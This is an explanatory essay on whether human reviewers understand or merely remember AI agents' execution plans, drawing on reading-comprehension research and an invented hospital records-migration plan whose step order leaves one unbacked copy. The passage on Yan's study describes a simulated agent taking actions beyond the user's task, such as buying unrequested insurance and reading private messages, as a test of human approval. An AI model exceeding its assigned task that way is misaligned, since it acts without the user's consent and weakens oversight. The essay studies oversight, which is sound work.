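# Testing whether a reader understands a plan or only remembers it

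## Remembering a plan and understanding it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, for example by editing files, sending messages or running commands. Many of them first show the user a plan, a list of the steps they propose to take, and proceed only if a person, called the reviewer, approves it. This gives the reviewer a chance to catch a misread request or a bad procedure before it does damage. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan is itself complex AI output, and that people may accept it uncritically when it looks coherent and plausible.

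Clicking "approve" records a reviewer's decision but not how they reached it, so a thoughtful approval and an empty one look the same afterwards. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that someone who understands nothing of the output can satisfy oversight that only asks them to approve or reject. Lumbroso does not blame the approval step itself. A one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

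To tell whether a reviewer understands a plan or only remembers it, you have to test what they can do with it. Psychologists who study reading have worked on a very similar problem for decades, mostly with students and textbooks. A student may be able to recite a paragraph about the heart without knowing what would happen if a valve leaked. The psychologists explain this by saying that a reader can remember what a text says without forming a mental picture of what it describes.

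### The records plan

Take an invented example. A hospital wants to move its patient records to new servers overnight, and an AI agent proposes six steps.

1. 22:00: start a log of edits.
2. 22:00 to 01:00: copy the records to the new servers while the wards keep editing the old ones.
3. 01:00: make the wards read-only and replay the log on the new servers, which takes 30 minutes.
4. 01:30: switch the wards to the new servers, where they can edit again.
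5. 02:00: erase the old copy.
6. 02:30: write a backup of the new servers to the old servers' disks, which have room for one full copy. This takes an hour.

The log is needed because the wards keep working during the three hours of copying. If the agent copies a patient's record at 22:15 and a nurse changes a dose in it at 23:30, the nurse's edit goes to the old servers and the copy on the new ones is out of date. Replaying the log means applying all the edits since 22:00, in order, to the copied records. The wards are read-only during the replay, so staff can look at records but cannot change them, and no new edits arrive.

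On a first reading the plan looks careful. It has a log and a pause for catching up, and it ends with a backup.

### Three levels of representation

Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch's *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983) distinguishes several levels at which a reader represents a text, three of which matter for a plan.

The surface form is the reader's memory of the text's exact words and syntax. A reader who still has the surface form of step 5 remembers that the wording was "erase the old copy" and not "delete the earlier copy". This memory fades quickly. According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually keep the exact wording of only the clause they are reading.

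The textbase is the reader's memory of what the text states, apart from its wording. Psychologists usually describe it as a network of propositions, small units of meaning such as "the agent erases the old copy" and "the erasure is at 02:00". A reader with a good textbase of the records plan can list all six steps in order, with their times, in their own words. Even this takes a little inference, because step 5 does not specify which copy is the old one, and the reader has to infer that it means the records on the old servers. Graesser and Zwaan count a few such gap-filling inferences as part of the textbase.

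The situation model is the reader's representation of the situation the text describes, combined with what the reader already knows. For the records plan, it would include which disks hold which data at each hour, where the wards' edits are going, and what the hospital could still recover if something broke. Much of this comes from outside the text. For example, the plan doesn't include the fact that a half-written backup is useless for restoring a hospital's records, so the reader has to know that already.

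Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, give an example from an instructional text on the heart. Two of its sentences explain that blood can flow from the atria (the upper chambers) down into the ventricles (the lower ones) because the walls between them have openings, and that these openings are called valves because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. To understand this, the reader must recall that the heart has two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber and a valve in between. A reader who doesn't may still have a correct textbase, and could repeat the sentences by rote and even report that they were about valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works.

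Kintsch and Rawson use "levels" as a convenient name for different kinds of information and do not claim that the mind stores each kind separately. Kintsch's construction-integration model is one account of how readers build these representations, and experimenters have found ways to measure them separately. For a reviewer's problem to arise, it only has to be possible to have a good textbase and a poor situation model at the same time.

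Kintsch's 1994 article, *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning*, centres on that possibility. Kintsch uses "remembering a text" to mean being able to reproduce it, whether word for word, in paraphrase or as a summary. "Learning from a text" means being able to use its content in a new way, for instance to solve a problem that isn't in the text. A textbase is enough for remembering, but learning requires a situation model and so depends heavily on what the reader already knew.

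A reviewer can also understand a plan without remembering it well. The reviewer might forget the step numbers and half of the times but know that the whole archive depends on one set of machines for part of the night. This reviewer would do badly on a memory test but is the person the hospital wants to judge the plan, especially since the plan is normally on the screen while the reviewer decides, and anyone can look up a time.

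### Questions that separate the two

Researchers use different kinds of questions to test whether a reader understands a plan or only remembers it. A recall question asks for something the text states. An inference question asks for something the text doesn't state but that follows from several of its statements, or from one statement and background knowledge. A what-if question changes one condition of the plan and asks what would then happen. A transfer question asks the reader to use the plan's method on a new problem, such as moving a shop's order book without closing the shop. Testers can also put a deliberate error in the plan, called a planted flaw, and see whether the reader finds it.

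Lumbroso proposes something close to a what-if question for evaluating the written records that agents leave of their decisions. A record scores well if a second reader can use it to predict what the agent does when a condition changes. Lumbroso supports this test with argument and illustration, without controlled data. Although the test is meant to evaluate the record, the same question would evaluate the reader if a good record were held fixed.

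"When does the agent erase the old copy?" is a recall question about the records plan. The answer, 02:00, is in step 5.

An example of an inference question is "After the wards have moved to the new servers, how long do those servers hold the only full copy of the records that the plan provides for?" The answer is ninety minutes, from 02:00 to 03:30. No step contains that figure, so the reader has to combine the erasure at 02:00 with the start of the hour-long backup at 02:30, and has to know that an unfinished backup does not count as a full copy.

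A reviewer with an accurate textbase and not much else can answer the recall question at once, and could recite the other five steps too. The same reviewer may well answer the inference question by saying that there is no such period, because the plan includes a backup. The plan does include one, but the period still occurs that night. Another plausible answer is thirty minutes, found by subtracting 02:00 from 02:30. A reviewer who gives this answer has at least combined two steps, but has wrongly assumed that the backup exists as soon as it starts.

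A reader with a working situation model could fill in something like the following table, little of which the plan states outright.

| Time | Where the wards can edit | Full copy on the old servers' disks? | Full copy on the new servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00–01:00 | Old servers | Yes, up to date | No, copying in progress |
| 01:00–01:30 | Nowhere | Yes, up to date | No, edits still missing |
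| 01:30–02:00 | New servers | Yes, as of 01:00 | Yes, up to date |
| 02:00–02:30 | New servers | No | Yes, up to date |
| 02:30–03:30 | New servers | No, backup in progress | Yes, up to date |
| From 03:30 | New servers | Yes, the backup | Yes, up to date |

The inference question needs the words "after the wards have moved" because the table also shows only one full copy before 01:30, on the old servers. The hospital was presumably in that position before the move began, unless it keeps other backups that the plan leaves out, and a good reviewer would ask about those. The later gap is different because the plan creates it by destroying a usable copy before a replacement exists.

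### Why the harm lies between the steps

No single step creates the ninety-minute gap. Erasing old data after a move and making a backup are both routine. A reviewer who asks of each step "would I allow this?" can honestly answer yes six times and still approve a plan under which the hospital could lose its records if a disk failed at 02:45.

Such a reviewer has missed a dependency, a link between two steps of a plan where one makes the other possible, necessary or harmful. The records plan has all three kinds. Copying the records while the wards are editing them makes the replay in step 3 necessary. Erasing the old copy makes the backup possible, since the disks have room for only one. The erasure at 02:00 is dangerous because the backup comes late.

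Dependencies also limit how the plan can be repaired. A reviewer who notices the gap may want to swap steps 5 and 6 so that the backup comes before the erasure, but the backup will not fit while the old copy is still in place. Closing the gap requires disk space somewhere else. A reviewer who sees one dependency but misses a related one can therefore suggest a correction that fails at 02:00.

Even a very good reader cannot detect some faults in a plan just by reading it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reviews 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two plans. One task was to name the country that originated the sport played by a team called the Auckland Aces. The popular plan had users look this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who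 followed it got the right answer. A reader could not have predicted from the wording of the popular plan how the search tool would behave.

The gap in the records plan differs from the Auckland Aces fault because everything needed to find it is either in the plan or common knowledge among people who run servers. Questioning a reviewer before approval can only test for faults like this gap. Somebody has to try the plan out to find faults like the Auckland Aces one.

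### What people who authorise agents understand

There is little good evidence on how well reviewers understand whole plans. There is more on the smaller decision of whether to grant a permission request, in which an agent stops mid-task to ask if it may run a command, change a file or access an outside resource.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what the agents do only partly or not at all. "I only understand the output of what it's giving me," one said. In the survey, by contrast, 73.0% of respondents believed that they fully understood the agent's behaviour, 24.3% reported partial understanding and 0.9% reported none.

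The difference may arise because people discover the gaps in their understanding when they have to talk for half an hour, but the data cannot establish this. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because survey respondents chose from fixed options while interviewees answered freely. They also note that the survey figures are self-assessments, which are typically higher than real understanding.

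The survey contains a hint of this. Of the same 115 people, 62.6% said they doubted that agents were really doing what they claimed. Given how many claimed full understanding, at least 41 respondents must have given both answers. The answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can know in general how a tool works and still distrust its reports. But a reviewer in that position would have trouble predicting what the agent will do once they click to approve an action. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

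In the survey, 73.9% of practitioners said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its logs or displayed reasoning. Most of this checking happens during or after the work. That is often good enough for code under version control, because a developer can undo a bad change. But a reviewer of the records plan who understands step 5 only after seeing the empty disks can no longer prevent the loss.

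People don't always read permission requests carefully. Among the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one of these answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A reviewer with that habit would look closely at step 5 of the records plan, but might not go on to check the length of the backup in step 6.

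All of this is self-reported. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed what 113 people without a software background did when they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task the user had set. The simulation described every action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. Thirty-four participants were asked to approve or reject each action, and they allowed 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped the task (40.3%). Thirty of them allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, which seems harmless, and 12 allowed the agent to read private messages.

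An approval of this kind does not prove that the participant misunderstood the plan. They may have known exactly what a $12 travel insurance policy was and decided that it was a good idea, although nobody had asked for it. Some other approvals are harder to explain that way. One group in the experiment wrote standing rules for the agent in advance, and most of them chose to have it ask each time. Before the simulated day, people in this group had said that the agent should never take certain actions, but when 56 such actions came up for approval, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details or been approving requests without considering them, and the approvals alone are not enough to tell which.

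A reviewer's own sense of understanding a plan also can't show whether they understand it. In Yan's study, the group that wrote its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group asked to approve each action. Yet Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control they felt they had or how well they thought they understood. The study also used single actions, each with its consequence stated beside the button, whereas someone reviewing a plan has to work out the consequences from the steps.

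## How a reader turns a text into a model of a situation

A reader of step 5 of the records plan has to infer that "the old copy" means the records on the old servers. The only copying so far was in step 2, which put records on the new servers, so someone who only matched words could conclude that the agent is about to erase the records on the new servers. Most readers probably settle on the right meaning without noticing the other one. *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) introduced the construction-integration model, an account of how they do it.

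### Construction and integration

In the first phase, construction, simple rules turn sentences into propositions, retrieve related knowledge from memory and draw inferences. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, call these rules "dumb" because the rules ignore context and so produce useless and contradictory items along with the right ones. From a sentence about a masked gunman robbing a bank, they produce one proposition in which he robs a financial institution and another in which he robs a riverbank.

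The second phase, integration, weakens the items that don't fit the context. Each item has an activation, a number for how prominent it is in the reader's representation. Activation spreads along the links between items. The financial sense of "bank" gains activation because it is linked to the money and the gunman, while the riverside sense has almost no links and loses activation.

Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, argues that comprehension is more flexible than older theories assumed. In those theories, a schema, the reader's stored knowledge of a typical situation such as a restaurant visit, lets relevant inferences through and blocks the rest from the start. Kintsch applied his model to an eight-sentence story about a woman who goes grocery shopping and gets annoyed. The shopping schema became the strongest item in the network, but the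 annoyance, which is not part of a normal shopping trip, remained in it too. Information that fits the schema still has an advantage, so a reviewer who expects server moves to end with a backup could find step 6 reassuring and pay little attention to its timing.

### A worked example

The table below shows a small network for the records plan, with invented link strengths. P1 comes from step 4, P2 and P3 are the two readings of step 5, and P4 comes from step 6. P5 is an inference the reader adds.

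| Proposition | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: The wards switch from the old servers to the new ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2: The agent erases the records on the old servers | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3: The agent erases the records on the new servers | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P4: The old servers' disks have room for one full copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P5: The old servers' disks need clearing before a backup will fit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

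Two propositions have a link of 1 if they mention the same servers. This is a simple form of what Kintsch and Rawson call argument overlap, where propositions refer to the same concept. P2 and P3 have a link of −1 because step 5 cannot mean both. Each proposition also has a link of 1 to itself.

The five activations form a list, or vector, and each starts at 0.2. In every cycle the model multiplies the vector by the matrix of links, so a proposition's new activation is the sum of the five old ones, each multiplied by its link to that proposition. In the first cycle P1 receives 0.2 from all five and reaches 1.0. P3 receives 0.2 from P1 and 0.2 from itself but loses 0.2 because of P2, so it stays at 0.2. The five results are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 3.4. The model divides each by 3.4 to bring the total back to 1, then starts the next cycle. It stops when the activations hardly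 change from one cycle to the next.

| | Start | After 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| P2 (right reading) | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.234 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| P3 (wrong reading) | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| P4 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| P5 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.250 |

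Although the matrix doesn't mark P2 as correct, the wrong reading fades because only P1 supports it, while P1, P4 and P5 all support P2.

### Short links and long links

Kintsch and colleagues ran this kind of computation on a two-sentence text in which Nick decides to go to the movies and looks in the newspaper to see what is playing. Their network had 38 elements, each starting at 1/38, and it settled after seven cycles. Words and phrases represented the surface form, propositions represented the textbase, and a "going to the movies" schema represented the situation model.

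The strength of a link between two elements depended on how many steps apart they were in the network for their level. In the surface form and the textbase, an element had a link of 5 to itself, 3 to its immediate neighbours and 0 to anything further away. In the situation model, it had a link of 4 to itself, and 3, 2 and 1 to elements one, two and three steps away. With these values, the overall model closely matched how often people in an experiment said they recognised various kinds of sentence. It no longer matched when the researchers gave the longer-range values to the surface form and textbase, or the short-range values to the situation model.

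If this is right, a question that connects distant parts of a plan is more likely to need a situation model. "What does the agent start doing half an hour after it erases the old copy?" connects two neighbouring steps, and a reader with a good textbase can answer it. A harder question is "At 02:15, could the hospital rebuild its records from the log of edits alone?" This connects steps 1 and 5, which are far apart and share no terms. The answer is no, because the log holds only the changes made since 22:00, and the agent has just erased the copy someone could have applied them to. A reader who only remembers that the plan includes a log may well say yes.

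The knowledge a question requires matters as well as the distance between the steps it joins. The question about the ninety-minute gap joins adjacent steps, 5 and 6, but it also requires the reader to know that an unfinished backup is useless.

The evidence for these values is thin. Kintsch and colleagues found them by what they call "unsystematic trial-and-error", and compared predictions for one very short text with results averaged over 18 longer ones. They admit that the good fit might come from their design decisions and not from the theory. The values are a reason to include questions about distant steps in a test, but a tester can't use them to predict how much harder those questions will be.

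### Who chooses the links?

Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2008) raise this worry as a general objection in *World Knowledge in Computational Models of Discourse Comprehension*. Although the construction phase is supposed to retrieve knowledge blindly, in practice the researcher decides what knowledge goes into the network and how strong the links are, usually afresh for each text. A successful result may therefore reflect the researcher's understanding of the text rather than the model's.

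One of their examples is the headline "Iraqi head seeks arms". Kintsch and two co-authors had shown that the model could reject the reading about body parts, but all the knowledge they added, such as that governments have heads and that arms are weapons, was linked only to the correct reading. If they had also added that heads and arms are parts of the body, the model would have settled on the wrong reading.

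The records network has the same weakness. Suppose that instead of P5 the reader thinks of another true fact, that the copy on the new servers was out of date until the replay. This fact links to P1 and P3 but not to P2 or P4. The two readings of step 5 now end with equal values of 0.15. With one more fact about the new servers, the wrong reading ends with a much higher value than the right one.

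Kintsch responded by taking the link values from latent semantic analysis, which calculates how closely words are related from how people use them in a large collection of texts. The researcher then no longer picks the numbers. Frank and colleagues reply that these numbers often don't work. Kintsch's original network used a negative link between "candy" and "building" to select the building meaning of "mint" over the sweet. Latent semantic analysis gives that pair a positive value of 0.14, the same as for "money" and "building".

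They also argue that the method captures how words are related but not what causes what. Kintsch had extended it to whole propositions, and they tried the extension on a sentence about a student washing a table. It gave "the table was tired" as a closer match to the sentence than "the student was tired". This is a serious failing for judging a plan, since the reviewer mostly needs to know what each step will cause.

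Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, add that Kintsch's model is mainly a model of the textbase, with a few items of knowledge attached. Their alternative, the Distributed Situation Space model, represents situations directly. It covers a tiny world with two characters, Bob and Jilly, and 14 basic events such as playing soccer, getting tired or winning. The model learns from 250 example situations which events tend to occur together and which tend to follow others, and it applies this knowledge to every story. If Bob and Jilly are outside and playing together, soccer becomes more likely and a computer game less likely. If one of them then wins, they can't have been playing with the dog. The model makes inferences by filling in the rest of the situation, whereas Kintsch's model selects among items it has already produced.

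The model can only handle stories about Bob and Jilly, and Frank and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether it would work with a realistic amount of knowledge. They argue that nobody can properly test the construction-integration model, which they don't claim to have refuted, until its knowledge is fixed in advance. They suggest giving it a small world of its own.

I think their objection succeeds against using the model to predict what a particular reviewer will understand. It is much weaker against the distinction between textbase and situation model, which researchers can test on readers without any simulation. Testers could likewise choose the facts that make their preferred answer correct, so they should write down the situation, and the background knowledge it requires, before they write the questions. This is easier to do for a six-step plan than for a novel.

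### What a situation model keeps track of

Sentences can share terms without describing a single situation. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, quote a passage that begins with a fight between two Danish fishmongers and moves on to a cousin in prison, a wife's lost bathing cap and her double-parked car. Each sentence is linked to the one before, but the reader does not form a coherent scene.

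In 1995 Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed the event-indexing model, in which readers index each event on five dimensions: time, space, cause, intention and the persons or objects involved. The more of these an event shares with earlier events, the easier it is to fit in. In a study of short stories, people read more slowly when a sentence jumped in time, and slower still if the new event also had no causal connection to the earlier ones.

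For the records plan, the time dimension would include when each step starts, how long it lasts and which steps overlap. Readers tend to assume that a text lists events in the order they happen, with no significant gap between them. Both assumptions are wrong here, because the log and the copying run at the same time although the plan lists them one after the other, and half an hour passes between the erasure and the start of the backup.

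The space dimension would hold the locations shown in the earlier hour-by-hour table. A reviewer may be weakest on this dimension. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers keep track of locations unless someone asks them to. Readers do better when a location matters causally. In one experiment, they kept a pushpin's location more readily in mind if a character might step on it. A reviewer who doesn't yet see any danger in step 5 has little reason to keep track of where the copies are.

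Cause covers the dependencies between steps, for instance that the erasure both frees disk space and destroys the hospital's fallback. Intention covers the purpose of each step, such as why the agent keeps a log or makes the wards read-only. Readers keep a goal in mind until someone achieves it, so a reviewer who thinks the goal is to get the wards onto the new servers may relax after step 4, before the riskiest part of the night.

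The persons and objects are the ward staff, the agent, the log and the copies of the patient records. In a story, readers organise much of this around a main character. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that in other kinds of text an object can take that role, such as the heart in a textbook chapter about it. In this plan, that object would be the patient records, and a reviewer could follow them through the night.

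The event-indexing model covers how strongly two events are connected but, as Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge, not which came first or which caused the other. In a plan, "erase, then back up" and "back up, then erase" involve the same agent, disks and data, so the model could treat them as equally well connected, even though only one order puts the hospital at risk of losing data. The five dimensions are therefore more useful for choosing what to ask about than for marking the answers.

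### When the reader lacks the knowledge

A reader without the relevant knowledge would be missing P5 in the worked example. If we delete P5 and run the computation again, the wrong reading still fades to zero, and P1, P2 and P4 settle at 0.333 each. This reader's textbase is fine, since they have understood step 5 correctly and kept everything the network took from the plan. But their situation model is thin, so they don't know why the erasure has to come before the backup and might suggest swapping the two.

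Kintsch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 39 people read short texts introducing the programming language LISP. Half had never programmed. The others knew another language, Pascal, so they already had a general idea of what a function is. Given enough time, both groups accepted about 93% of the sentences that came word for word from the texts.

The programmers accepted more correct inferences the longer they thought, while the beginners tended to accept them at first and then became less sure. The researchers' explanation is that the beginners were judging each sentence by how closely it resembled the text. To simulate a beginner, they set every link in the situation model to 0 and kept the other values from the movie example. The simulated beginner's activation for a correct inference rose faster than the simulated programmer's but levelled off lower, which roughly matches the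 difference between the two groups. If the explanation is right, someone testing whether a reviewer has a situation model should give them time to think, because a hurried "yes" may only mean that the statement sounds like the plan.

Readers don't always use the knowledge they have. Richter and Singer (2017) add a third process, validation, to activation and integration. In validation, readers check new information against what they already know and what they have read so far. Richter and Singer report that readers often fail to revise their representation of a text when they should. For example, a reviewer may know that a half-written backup is useless and still believe at step 6 that the records have been safe all night.

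## Measuring memory for wording, stated content and situation separately

A reviewer who thinks the hospital's records are safe all night may have forgotten that the agent erases the old copy at 02:00. Another reviewer with the same belief may remember every step but never have considered steps 5 and 6 together. We could not tell why either of them is wrong from a single score for how much of the plan they remember. Psychologists learn more by showing readers several versions of a sentence and comparing how often they accept each one.

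### Four versions of a sentence

In *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986) asked students who knew nothing about the programming language LISP to read a 742-word manual on the kinds of data it accepts. The simplest kind is the atom, a single item such as PSY100, which may not contain a dot. The students then judged whether each sentence in a series had appeared word for word in the manual. Some had, and the researchers had altered the rest in one of three ways.

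| Version | Example | Original wording? | Stated in the manual? | True of LISP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom that concludes with a number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrased | PSY100 is a legal atom which ends with a numeral | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning-changed but true | PSY100 is a legal atom which begins with a letter | No | No | Yes |
| False | PSY.100 is a legal atom that contains a dot | No | No | No |

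Each version differs from the one above it in a single column. If students accept originals more often than paraphrases, they must remember some of the wording, because both versions state the same thing. If they accept paraphrases more often than meaning-changed sentences, they must remember what the manual states, because both are true. If they accept meaning-changed sentences more often than false ones, they must have some grasp of LISP itself, because the manual states neither.

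### Calculating d'

Some people say yes more readily than others, which distorts a plain comparison of percentages. Schmalhofer and Glavanov therefore used d', a measure of how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, whatever the person's general readiness to say yes:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

For memory of stated content, the hit rate is the share of paraphrases a reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of meaning-changed sentences they accept. The measure d' is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader who accepts 84% of the paraphrases and 16% of the meaning-changed sentences has a d' of about 2, and a reader who accepts both equally often has a d' of 0. The same formula works for any two kinds of item, including sound and flawed plans.

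The idea behind the formula is that every sentence feels familiar to some degree, and the reader says yes if the feeling is strong enough. A more cautious reader requires a stronger feeling and says yes less often to both kinds of sentence. But the difference in average familiarity between the two kinds stays the same, and d' estimates that difference.

In the second of their three experiments, students who expected to write a summary accepted 72.6% of original sentences, 73.2% of paraphrases, 48.9% of meaning-changed sentences and 16.5% of false ones. The corresponding z values are 0.601, 0.619, −0.028 and −0.974. Subtracting each z value from the one before it gives memory scores of −0.02 for wording, 0.65 for stated content and 0.95 for the situation. Students who expected a programming task accepted 76.0%, 63.6%, 56.4% and 16.1% of the same four sentence types, respectively.

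| | Summary group, from pooled rates | Summary group, reported mean | Programming group, from pooled rates | Programming group, reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Stated content | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Situation | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.42 |

The pooled rates don't reproduce the reported means because Schmalhofer and Glavanov calculated d' for each student and then averaged the scores. Suppose one reader accepts 90% of paraphrases and 50% of meaning-changed sentences, and a more cautious reader accepts 50% and 10%. Each has a d' of 1.28, but their pooled rates are 70% and 30%, which give a d' of only 1.05. A tester who pools answers from reviewers who differ in how readily they accept sentences can underestimate how well each one understands the plan.

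### How the reader's goal changes the scores

Each experiment used 64 students. Half expected to write a brief summary of the manual, and half expected to write and check LISP expressions. Both groups otherwise received the same instructions.

In the first experiment, the summary group spent longer reading overall (407 seconds against 326). Per word, they spent the most time on the introduction, the outline and the closing summary, while the programming group spent the most on the paragraphs that introduced the basic concepts of LISP.

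In the second experiment, everyone studied for nine minutes and took the sentence test immediately afterwards. The summary group averaged 0.84 for stated content and 1.15 for the situation, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The programming group averaged 0.25 and 1.42, a reliable difference. The groups did about equally well overall, so the programming group's pattern was not just a result of more careful reading. Their expected use of the manual seems to have changed what they learned from it. If this carries over to plans, a reviewer who expects to describe the plan to a manager may remember its stated content better but understand the situation less well than one who expects to be on call at 02:30.

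The two groups were about equally good at spotting false sentences, each accepting about 16% of them. The programming group's situation score was higher almost entirely because it accepted more of the meaning-changed sentences. Those acceptances were errors, since the question was whether a sentence had appeared word for word. Because a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a plan, the rejection of false sentences may matter more for reviewers than the combined score.

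Schmalhofer and Glavanov had not expected the programming group to remember the wording better. They suggested that these students had studied the examples more closely and still had them in short-term memory. In the third experiment, students worked on an unrelated text for about 15 minutes between the reading and the test, and neither group showed reliable memory for wording.

The third experiment also measured how fast each kind of information became available. A tone sounded every two seconds, and at each tone the students had to answer yes or no. They gave the first answer before they saw the sentence and the last one 11 seconds after it appeared. One second after a sentence appeared, the summary group accepted 59% of false sentences and 66% of meaning-changed ones. By five seconds, they accepted only 18% of false sentences but still accepted 55% of meaning-changed ones. The difference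 between paraphrases and meaning-changed sentences took longer to develop. At 11 seconds, they accepted 65% of paraphrases and 43% of meaning-changed sentences.

Schmalhofer and Glavanov concluded from this that readers retrieve information about the situation faster than information about what the text stated. They estimated from fitted curves that useful information first became available at about 0.7 seconds for the situation and 1.8 seconds for stated content, but cautioned that such estimates are often hard to interpret.

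The experiment with Pascal programmers and beginners, described in the previous section, seems to contradict this. Kintsch and colleagues concluded from it that the situation model contributes rather late, because the programmers accepted more correct inferences the longer they thought. The evidence for a difference between the two groups was also limited. On inferences, they differed reliably only in how their answers changed over time, not in their average across all the response times.

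The two experiments may be compatible, because the fast change in the first was in rejecting false sentences and the slow change in the second was in accepting true ones. A reader might quickly notice that a sentence conflicts with the rules of LISP but need longer to confirm that a sentence follows from them. But after one second the students could hardly tell true sentences from false ones, which is another reason to give reviewers time.

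### How long each kind of memory lasts

The hospital's reviewer might approve the plan in the afternoon and have to deal with a disk failure at 02:45. It would help to know which kind of memory the reviewer still has by then.

Kintsch and colleagues report an experiment by Susan Zimny that tested this. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar activities such as going to the movies. Each text had five test sentences: an original, a paraphrase, an inference that readers reliably make, a new sentence that suited the topic, and a new sentence unrelated to it. Different groups of readers took the test immediately or after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

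After four days, people were much more willing to say they had seen a sentence before, even an unrelated one. Zimny therefore converted the answers to d' scores, using the unrelated sentences as the baseline. The score for original sentences minus the score for paraphrases measured the strength of surface memory, paraphrases minus inferences measured the textbase, and inferences minus new sentences that suited the topic measured the situation model.

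Surface memory appeared only on the immediate test. Textbase memory was strong at first but declined, and was still above zero after four days. Situation memory stayed high throughout.

In a later study, from 2018, Fisher and Radvansky found a similar pattern over a much longer period, testing people's memory of stories for up to 12 weeks (described in Parra, Antes and Radvansky, 2024, *Event Cognition and Holistic versus Fragmented Remembering and Forgetting*). Readers lost the wording soon after reading. Their memory of the stated ideas dropped sharply after a week and kept getting worse, but they forgot little about the events themselves.

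A reviewer's situation model of a plan may not last as well. Kintsch and colleagues warn that forgetting rates depend on the task and the material. Some experiments have found long-lasting memory for wording, and others have found that people forget the situation.

Zimny's texts were also about activities that everyone knows. A reader who remembers only that Nick went to the movies can work out four days later that he wanted to see a film. Some of what looks like lasting memory of the situation could therefore be general knowledge. General knowledge would help much less with the records plan, which is dangerous because it departs from the usual order. A reviewer who fills gaps in memory with what normally happens in a server move might well wrongly recall that the agent makes the backup first and erases the old copy afterwards.

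### Four sentences about step 5

A tester could write the four versions for step 5 of the records plan like this.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | 02:00: erase the old copy. |
| Paraphrased | 02:00: delete the earlier copy. |
| True but unstated | From 02:00 until the backup ends, only one full copy exists. |
| False | From 02:00 until the backup ends, two full copies exist. |

The third sentence assumes that the hospital has no other backups. The last two sentences are nearly identical, so it is hard to choose between them by style.

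The paraphrase and the true unstated sentence are less well matched. The paraphrase is short and covers only step 5, while the unstated sentence is longer and also involves step 6, so reviewers may accept the paraphrase more often simply because it is easier to read. Schmalhofer and Glavanov reduced this problem by building all their altered sentences from words and phrases in the manual and giving them the same two-part form. For the records plan, the tester could use a paraphrase that covers both steps, such as "The agent deletes the earlier copy at 02:00 and starts the backup at 02:30."

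A bigger difficulty is the small number of sentences. One set for each step gives six sentences of each version, and a reviewer may well accept all six true ones and none of the false ones. In that case d' can't be calculated, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a yes and half a no to the answers for each version, which gives this reviewer a d' of 2.93. If they get one of the twelve sentences wrong, their score falls to 2.26. That 0.67 drop is more than twice the difference in situation scores between Schmalhofer and Glavanov's two groups. With so few sentences, d' can be used to compare groups of reviewers but is a poor measure of one person.

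### What the subtraction assumes

Schmalhofer and Glavanov assume that readers combine their memory of the wording, memory of the content and knowledge of the situation into one feeling of familiarity, for instance by adding them up. If readers do something else, subtracting one score from another won't isolate any one of the three.

A student who has memorised the manual and also understands LISP perfectly would get a situation score of zero. Asked whether each sentence appeared word for word, this student would accept all the originals and reject everything else, including the meaning-changed sentences. The score would be zero because the student would reject true and false unstated sentences alike. The test measures understanding only when the reader's memory for the text is poor enough for understanding to affect the answers.

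Each time a reader accepts a meaning-changed sentence, their score for stated content goes down and their situation score goes up. Some of the contrast between the summary and programming groups therefore comes from how the scores are calculated. But the programming group also accepted fewer paraphrases (63.6% against 73.2%), which lowers the score for stated content and raises the score for wording without affecting the situation score, so the overlap in scoring doesn't explain the whole contrast.

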